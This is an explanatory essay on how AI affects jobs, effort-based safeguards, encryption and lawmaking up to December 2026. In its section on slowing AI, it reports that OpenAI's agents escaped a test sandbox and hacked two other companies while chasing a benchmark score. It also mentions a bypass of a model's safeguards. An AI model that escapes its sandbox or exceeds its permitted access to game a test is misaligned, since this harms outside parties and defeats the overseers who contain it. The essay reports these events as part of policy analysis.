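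Studies that observe which firms adopt AI give better evidence of its effect on employment, but their results conflict. According to Meng and Chen's review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms hired fewer junior workers after adopting AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no such decline in Denmark. Another study linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In France, employers hired fewer young people into jobs highly exposed to AI, but also ended fewer of their contracts. Different employment rules may explain some of these differences, since a firm that can't easily dismiss people will adjust by not hiring.

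The gap may also be a sign of adjustment. In the household survey, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations barely changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. The share of the age group with a job was 72.3% in 2022 and 72.0% in the latest period. Young people seem to be finding work elsewhere, as the theory about new generations predicts. But they may lose training, because many people learn to do senior jobs by working in junior ones. A law firm that saves money by not hiring juniors this year will have nobody to promote in ten years.

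Permanent exit is mainly a risk for older workers. In a January 2024 survey of displaced workers used in Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), about 4% of those aged 20 to 34 had left the labour force, compared with 18% of those aged 55 to 67. The paper shows that even if AI displaces the young first, older workers can make up most of the permanent exits, because they retrain more slowly and have fewer years left to recover the cost. A study that follows only workers in their twenties could therefore miss most of the lasting harm.

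### The national figures at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. The economy had gained an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year.

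These figures give little evidence that AI caused the slowdown. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) says hiring was flat in every major industry, but AI should affect some industries much more than others. CBS News links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment was 4.0%.

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is roughly 0.03% of the labour force a year. The slower of the two adoption paths above, with 30% of work automated, peaks at more than forty times that rate. Goldman also estimates that employment in data-centre construction is 319,000 jobs above trend, although few of the people who lost office jobs will have moved into it.

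The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It may also use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which reduces employment without any layoffs.

Adoption could still be fast even if few workers are being displaced now. When 1% of the eventual automation has happened, it displaces 0.06% of the workforce a year at κ = 0.2 and 0.24% at κ = 0.8, and ordinary changes in hiring would hide either figure. The halfway point is then 23 years away at κ = 0.2 but less than six at κ = 0.8. The unemployment rate can also understate displacement, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

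### How to tell slow adjustment from no shock

If employment has changed little, AI may have displaced few people so far, or displaced more who quickly found other work. Neither case would support premise 3. Some measurements based on the models would help distinguish both cases from slow adjustment.

| Measurement | AI has displaced few people | Displaced workers adjust quickly | Displaced workers adjust slowly |
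|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms | Little difference | Fall in the exposed jobs | Fall in the exposed jobs |
| Time that displaced workers take to find lasting work | No change | No change | Rises as more people lose jobs |
| Older displaced workers who leave the labour force | No change | No change | Rise |
| Pay in the jobs that gain from AI | No change | Rises briefly | Rises for years before employment catches up |

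So far, researchers have concentrated on the first row, which can show that AI displaces workers but not how well they adjust. The second row matters most for the retraining model. Levy Yeyati says the next step is to measure how completion rates change with the number of people waiting, and how fast capacity can grow. A town where several large employers cut office staff in the same year would be a good place to start, because its colleges and job centres would have a queue long before the country as a whole did.

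Meng and Chen want employers' records of whom they recruited, replaced and dismissed, linked to measures of AI use taken before those decisions. With these, researchers could tell whether firms have fewer junior workers because they dismissed them, left vacancies unfilled or never created the posts. Another test will come if interest rates fall and hiring recovers. If the youngest workers in exposed jobs still lag behind, it will be much harder to attribute the gap to an ordinary downturn.

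## Safeguards that relied on effort being expensive

Displaced office workers have to apply for new jobs, and AI has made job applications, like many other things, easy to produce. Employers used to learn something from a carefully written letter because it took an evening to write, and few people would spend an evening on a job they had little chance of getting. Many other institutions keep out the wrong people, or protect something valuable, by making the unwanted act laborious. If AI removes the labour before they find a replacement, the safeguard stops working even though nobody has abolished it.

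In the simplest version, a person applies for a job if

pV > c

where p is their chance of getting it, V is what the job is worth to them and c is the cost of applying. Suppose the job is worth 100 hours of effort. Someone who puts their chance at one in 20 will spend up to five hours on the application, while someone who puts it at one in 1,000 will spend no more than six minutes. If a decent application takes three hours, only the first person applies. If AI cuts the time to two minutes, both do. An employer who spends five minutes on each application needs less than two hours for 20 well-suited candidates, but more than 43 hours if 500 hopeless ones apply as well.

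The AI in this example only has to write a passable letter, which is far short of strong AI. The employer can also use AI to read the letters, which saves the 43 hours but doesn't recover the lost information. If strong and weak candidates send similar letters, reading them faster doesn't help the employer tell the candidates apart.

### Job applications

Economists have measured this loss on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them with written proposals. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Employers would pay a good deal more for a freelancer who had sent a closely tailored proposal before language models became common, but not afterwards. They then built a model of this market and simulated hiring when written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired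 the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The simulation is a limiting case, and employers can use other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a cover-letter tool that the same website introduced. Freelancers with access to the tool got more replies, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply fell by 51%. Employers began to give more weight to freelancers' work histories.

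Employers already had a second filter, work history, and turned to it without any central plan. This hurts applicants who have none. A young person looking for a first job could once make up for an empty CV with an unusually good cover letter, but AI has made that much harder.

### Conference papers

Theoretical computer scientists relied on the difficulty of proving things. A committee of researchers chooses the papers presented at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers.

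Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had tripled to 60,000. From these figures the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, so it changed the rules before the deadline. This is a small counterexample to the premise that nobody can foresee AI's effects well enough to prepare. The committee didn't need sophisticated forecasting, because it could look at what had just happened at similar conferences.

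The committee worried that AI lets people write papers on important open problems, and sometimes solve them, without understanding the problems or knowing why anyone cares about them. Such authors could not answer questions at the conference. STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires them to disclose any substantial use of AI. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which one author explains the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

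The video requires a person who had AI write the proof to put effort into understanding it, or at least seeming to. But AI can help with the slides, and nobody can ask questions during a recording, so an author could learn a script without being able to defend the proof. A live interview would be harder to fake. At half an hour per paper, though, interviews would take more than 830 hours, and the 99 committee members already have about 17 papers each, compared with the eight they would have had with 800 submissions.

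The total exceeded the expected range despite the new rules, but it might have been higher without them. Whether the rules help the committee choose well won't be clear before February 2027, when it announces its decisions.

If an outsider uses AI to prove an important theorem, the field gains. But more papers leave the committee less time for each one, so good work may get a hurried reading. AI can save reviewers some time. STOC offered authors automated feedback before they submitted to the 2026 edition, and reviewers for 2027 may use language models to check proofs and earlier work.

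FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has instead loosened a rule. It prohibited AI-generated text in 2026, but according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), it will now accept such text if authors disclose it and take responsibility for it. Disclosure may be the more realistic rule, since a prohibition that reviewers can't enforce mostly burdens the authors who obey it, but it doesn't limit the number of papers.

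### Schoolwork

Homework differs from a cover letter because much of its purpose is to make students practise. An employer who finds a better way to identify good candidates loses nothing when letters become easy to write, but a better way to mark students doesn't replace the practice they miss when homework becomes easy.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some of them practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. They did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where no one could use AI. A version of the chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

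In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. New York had earlier blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but reversed the decision about four months later.

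Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the districts still had little evidence on whether a ban would help. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students in those studies generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

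A school can also enforce a ban on AI only where it can see the students. If they can use AI on their homework, the teacher has to move graded work into the classroom, which takes lesson time from something else. Students who used AI to avoid practising in the meantime will need that practice later, perhaps when their next teacher assumes they already know the subject.

### Court filings

Writing a legal brief used to take a lawyer many hours, including time spent finding earlier decisions that supported the argument. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with such fabrications. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025.

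The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. AI-written filings without obvious errors don't appear in it, so they are much harder to count. They may also cause more work. A clerk can find out in a few minutes that a cited case is invented, and courts could automate the check. A long, competently written filing with no chance of success takes far longer to deal with, because the other side has to answer it and a judge has to read it.

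Courts have a reason not to restore the old barrier, however. Along with people who had no case, it kept out many who had good claims but couldn't afford a lawyer or didn't know how to write a complaint. Effort-based filters in hiring likewise kept out capable applicants who wrote badly in the employer's language. When AI removes such a filter, some of the people who get through should have got through before.

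### The mathematics behind encryption

Encryption also protects messages by making them laborious for other people to read. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets, and it protects most websites and messaging apps. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, it rests on an unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are much easier to do than to undo. In RSA, a widely used method, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a useful time.

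People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, although nobody has proved that it can't be broken quickly. Expert attention is scarce, but AI can supply much more of it.

One such test concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK is a candidate for a future US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that in July 2026 the company's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack in 60 hours of work, effectively halving the scheme's key strength. Anthropic published a second result at the same time, on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026),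 a blog post on cryptography, cautions that the two results differ greatly in quality.

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made two kinds of attack on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper after only weeks of research. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. The 1024-bit keys were already obsolete. NIST had told federal agencies to stop making signatures with them by the end of 2013, so anyone still relying on them has had more than a decade's warning.

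A more serious disclosure followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now in use on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start. The companies, which are not publishing their methods, say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the US government, which had referred to them three days before the announcement. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to replace it quickly.

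The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A quantum computer could break most public-key encryption now in use if anyone builds one large enough. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new findings don't affect them. But earlier the same week, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That research found no practical way to break them, though *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

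How much repair each discovery requires depends on how many people were using the method when AI found the weakness.

| Cryptography | Status when AI found the weakness | What the finding requires |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Candidate for a future standard | NIST can change or reject it before anyone depends on it |
| RSA with 1024-bit keys | Obsolete, but still in some old systems | The remaining users have to replace it |
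| Undisclosed methods in the December statement | In use on the internet | Organisations have to move to post-quantum methods |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | New standards that organisations are now adopting | No immediate repair, but a plan in case a later attack works |

The HAWK result is good news for defenders, because an AI found a weakness that two years of human review had missed, and found it before the scheme became a standard. According to a passage that Willison (2026) posted that July, there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography. NIST is still choosing some of the new methods and organisations are already replacing the old ones, so they can use what AI finds to choose well. This would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that public-key methods could rest on, but nothing published so far comes close to that.

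### How long replacement takes

The argument is strongest for methods nobody has adopted yet. When people already depend on a method, how fast they can replace it matters, and some timetables are years longer than others.

| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
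| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Existing systems | 2030, previously 2035 |

The federal deadline comes from a June 2026 executive order, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing*. Otto gives the deadline as 2030, but Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives it as 2031. Officials set it before the December disclosures, mainly with quantum computers in mind, so their preparations gave them a head start on a threat they had not planned for.

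Anthropic and OpenAI had previously expected to take several more years. They were able to bring the date forward so far, which suggests that the earlier pace had depended more on money and priority than on technical limits. A ministry with forty-year-old software will find this harder than two rich, young companies with many engineers.

In cybersecurity tests, the best models that anyone can download have been six or seven months behind the best closed ones. If the same delay applied to breaking cryptography, and started from late 2026, outsiders could have similar tools by roughly the middle of 2027. That is about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish, but some three years before the federal deadline. The delay could well be longer, because the two companies used unreleased models and cryptography may be harder than the tests. It could also be shorter if another laboratory is already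 close. Anthropic and OpenAI give this possibility as a reason to hurry, noting that laboratories outside America do such research too.

Keeping a weakness secret allows more time to repair it, but makes the repair harder to organise. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US government announced weaknesses without identifying them, while the experts who could have explained them stayed quiet. Someone running a hospital's computers can't tell from such an announcement whether to start with the patient records or the door locks, and Soghoian points out that doing major upgrades in a panic is expensive. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency did give some specific advice, telling operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

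New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. A spy who stored encrypted messages in 2020 can keep them until there is a way to read them, even if the sender installs new encryption in 2027.

### Machine-checked software

The best reason to expect defenders to keep up is that AI also reduces the effort needed for repair. Formal verification is the clearest example. Somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a second program checks each step. Testing can't do this because a tester can never try every input. People rarely used formal verification because it took so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

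In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Other programs reuse these libraries, so a fault in one can affect many products. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem.

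The total saving is far less than 123 times 20, because the new proofs are often much narrower than the seL4 proof, which showed that the whole system core did what its specification required. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a common and dangerous kind of fault, but the software could still send data to the wrong person. Even so, 123 projects got a kind of protection that most of their developers could never have afforded.

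AI lets people write with little effort, and verification, unlike the other defences in this section, does the same for checking. If AI writes a thousand flawed proofs, a checking program can reject them all without adding to anyone's workload. A conference committee can't screen a thousand papers this way, since even a correct proof may be unimportant, and an employer has no program that can verify an applicant's claim to be a hard worker. AI should therefore help defenders most where they can state exactly what they want and a machine can confirm that they have it.

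Verified software solves only part of the problem for encryption, because proving that a program carries out RSA correctly doesn't prove that RSA is hard to break. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that a practical method of factoring the numbers used in RSA would expose private keys even if the software had no faults.

### Early access for defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find faults in software. Defenders have the advantage before release, because they can search new code before attackers see it. Once software is in use, attackers can search it too, and the advantage goes to whoever searches first. Some AI developers therefore give defenders access to a new model before anyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large technology companies and some maintainers of open-source software access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix faults in their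 own products. In the December disclosures, the government likewise learned of the weaknesses before the public did.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly repairs reach the people who need them. If defenders get six months and half of the devices still at risk install the repair each month, fewer than 2% remain exposed at the end. If the devices can't accept updates and their owners replace a tenth of them each year, about 95% remain exposed after the same six months. A better model would find more faults in those devices, but their owners wouldn't replace them any sooner.

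Otto reports that in December the National Security Agency advised organisations to list where they use public-key cryptography and to decide what to do about equipment they can't update. The agency also stressed that being able to replace a cryptographic method, which engineers call crypto-agility, matters as much as the method's strength, since a product bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years. Crypto-agility is a sensible response to the doubts about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because it lets an organisation recover if it chooses the wrong method.

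Repairs also fall to people who may not have time for them. Soghoian notes that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He stopped paying rewards for reports of security faults at the end of January 2026 because the small team had received too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Reports used to be worth reading partly because faults were hard to find, so the people who repair software have also lost a filter that relied on effort. AI that finds real faults will help them only if somebody also pays for the checking and fixing.

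Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing encryption keys and certificates, told Otto that replacement will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organisations short of money and staff. Keyfactor profits when people hurry to make the change, but this point is hard to dispute. A cloud company can update its servers overnight and protect millions of customers without their noticing, but a small water company may have pump controllers that nobody can update, no list of the encryption it uses, and no money to replace the equipment before it wears out.

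## Whether law can keep up

A government could order water companies to replace controllers that nobody can update, but its officials would first have to learn of the weakness, decide what to require and find inspectors to check. The technology may have changed by the time they finish. This lag is called the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He expected some problems to stay under obsolete rules and others to have no meaningful oversight.

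### Where the time goes

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes governments as slow to "observe, interpret, and respond" to robots and other machines that combine AI with a body, and divides the delay into three lags. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where the machines are in use and how they change people's work. Institutional lag is the time between a confirmed sign of trouble and a real response, including the time spent working out what the sign means and which agency should act. Distributive lag is the time before help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the people who have lost out.

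The first lag could arise in a warehouse, for example, if robots took over carrying goods while people kept picking and packing them. Nobody would lose a job at first, so employment figures wouldn't change. Robot statistics show that factories worldwide had 177 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but not which tasks the robots had taken over. Liu wants large companies to report robots' operating hours and workers' hours for each kind of task. A review might then start automatically if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Nobody has tested these thresholds, and Liu acknowledges that general-purpose robots are still mostly in research and early trials.

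Liu also proposes a rule for when a lag ends, which is useful well beyond robots. A change in an enforceable duty, a formal investigation, or money that reaches the people affected counts as a response, but a speech or a preliminary consultation doesn't.

### The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, with duties that depend on how risky a use of AI is. High-risk uses include hiring, education and policing. The table compares the Act's progress with what leading AI systems could do. The figure for February 2025 comes from Bengio and colleagues, who give an equivalent figure of about half an hour for a year later.

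| Date | The AI Act | Leading AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 writes fluent text but is unreliable at programming and arithmetic |
| December 2023 | Lawmakers agree on a text with a new chapter on general-purpose models | GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act | GPT-4o solves about one in eight problems from a hard school mathematics competition |
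| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices start | Agents reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start | Models have just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers postpone the high-risk duties | Claude Mythos Preview improves the best attack on a signature scheme in 60 hours |
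| December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses such as hiring | Unknown |

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act regulated AI by its use, which works well when a system has a single use. A program that ranks job applicants is plainly a hiring tool, but a chatbot can rank applicants, write malware or help with homework. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal. The technology had overtaken the draft, but the negotiations lasted long enough for lawmakers to respond.

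The high-risk duties, by contrast, were late because the official technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were not ready. The Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments that included a postponement. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, six days before most of the duties would have started. The first of the missing standards came out in October.

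In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and late national authorities, neither of which has much to do with the speed of AI. Europe had noticed the issue more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the delay to these duties came after it had decided what to do. Slower AI progress would have exposed fewer people in the meantime, but the committees that missed two deadlines might well have missed them even if AI had stood still.

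The postponement lasts 16 months for uses such as hiring and a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but some of its effects will last longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies time to bring more systems under this exemption. Software may soon lose the exemption if its developer keeps improving it, though this also gives the developer a reason to put off improvements.

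The same regulation contains an example of fast lawmaking, a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers adopted it less than eight months after the Commission proposed the package, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Almost everyone condemns these uses, and banning them, unlike regulating hiring systems, doesn't require a committee to agree first on how a good system should work.

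### A threshold that aged in two months

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models sets a threshold that went out of date unusually quickly. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives the developer extra duties. This threshold was sensible in 2023 because models trained with more computation were usually more capable, and developers could estimate the figure before training began.

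The threshold counts the calculations used to train a model, but not those used to produce its answers. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model first works through 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps, the answer takes about a hundred times as many calculations and may be far better, but the training figure stays the same.

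OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to work in this way, in September 2024, two months after the EU published the Act. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the mathematics competition in the table with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. This increase involved no further training, so a threshold based on training could not have detected it.

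Lawmakers anticipated that the threshold could become outdated, so they let the Commission change it and apply the extra duties to models below it. But someone has to notice that such a model is dangerous, which brings back the observational lag that an automatic threshold was supposed to avoid. The threshold still works as a first filter because developers also keep training larger models.

### Three weeks in June 2026

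The United States acted much faster, without a new statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, after classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

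Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

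The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The department had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026), and access began to return the next day.

A government can evidently stop a frontier model within hours by using powers it already has, but those powers may be poorly suited to the risk. Export controls distinguish between people by nationality, while a way around a model's safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners. A rule written for the purpose could have restricted the risky function for everyone and left the rest of the model available.

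Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July it got what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now control who gets a frontier model early and when the public can have it, although Congress never gave them that power. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not one of the administration's usual opponents, makes a similar complaint in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes an involuntary licensing regime. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no basis in statute, but a court has little to stop when a company agrees to the government's request.

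Unpublished rules also make it hard for anyone else to adapt. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government still had not released its framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress accepts temporary restrictions if the government has to disclose them and companies can challenge them in court.

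### Objections to the pacing story

Some legal scholars reject the idea that law always lags behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses argues that much technological change needs no new law because existing rules already cover it. Problems arise when, for instance, it is unclear how an old rule applies, or the rule covers too much or too little. In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones objects to treating technology as an outside force that law can only react to.

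The first objection is right about much AI misuse. The June order told prosecutors to use existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against criminals who use AI. A New York judge fined two lawyers over invented cases without needing an AI statute. But an old rule may miss people it should cover. Criminal law can often punish someone who makes an abusive image, while Europe's new ban also applies to the company that sells the software. Social protection that starts when someone loses a job doesn't help a worker in Liu's warehouse whose hours are shrinking.

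Governments can also choose delay. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in the rescinded one. So for more than sixteen months, part of the American gap existed because Trump had rescinded the earlier order. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes an administration that opposed regulation in principle and then intervened in one company after another without stating its rules. Faster AI may have forced the administration to change course, but it did not cause that part of the gap. Europe's delay was only partly deliberate, since lawmakers chose to postpone the duties but nobody intended the standards to be late.

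Early rules can also be wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement gave more time without fixing this. Lawmakers have already weakened the Act's original requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI sufficiently. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. If lawmakers had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models.

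This argument for waiting is good when people use the time to learn and can repair the harm done meanwhile. It is weaker when a legislature can correct its mistakes quickly, as the EU did in eight months. An imperfect rule may then be better than none, which is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

### Proposals to slow AI down

The gap would also narrow if AI developed more slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company paused its training. Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

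A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for one immediately.

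They wanted government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both wait. If only one waits, it loses customers and researchers to the other. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on, whatever it expects the other to do, so both end up with a result they like less.

Companies could escape it by agreeing to wait, but competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety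 talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A general law already applies here, as Bennett Moses would expect, but it may hinder a remedy. A statute requiring companies to wait would avoid this problem, because they would not have to agree with each other.

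In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He later proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

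The faster developers build each model, the more the wait would slow progress. If a generation takes six months, adding two or three months reduces the pace by 25 to 33%. If AI shortens that to two months, the same wait reduces the pace by 50 to 60%. Two or three months is long enough to test a model and repair some software, but Europe's postponement alone was at least four times as long. The wait also restricts how developers use a new model in their own research, so it would give schools and courts no extra time to adjust to a model already on sale.

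David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the wait, which would bind whoever had the strongest model, and in November 2026 that was arguably Anthropic. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by applying the duties only to the most capable models, so that a small company would face them only once it had caught up.

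By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and write into law the government's power to block dangerous models, which it used in June. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

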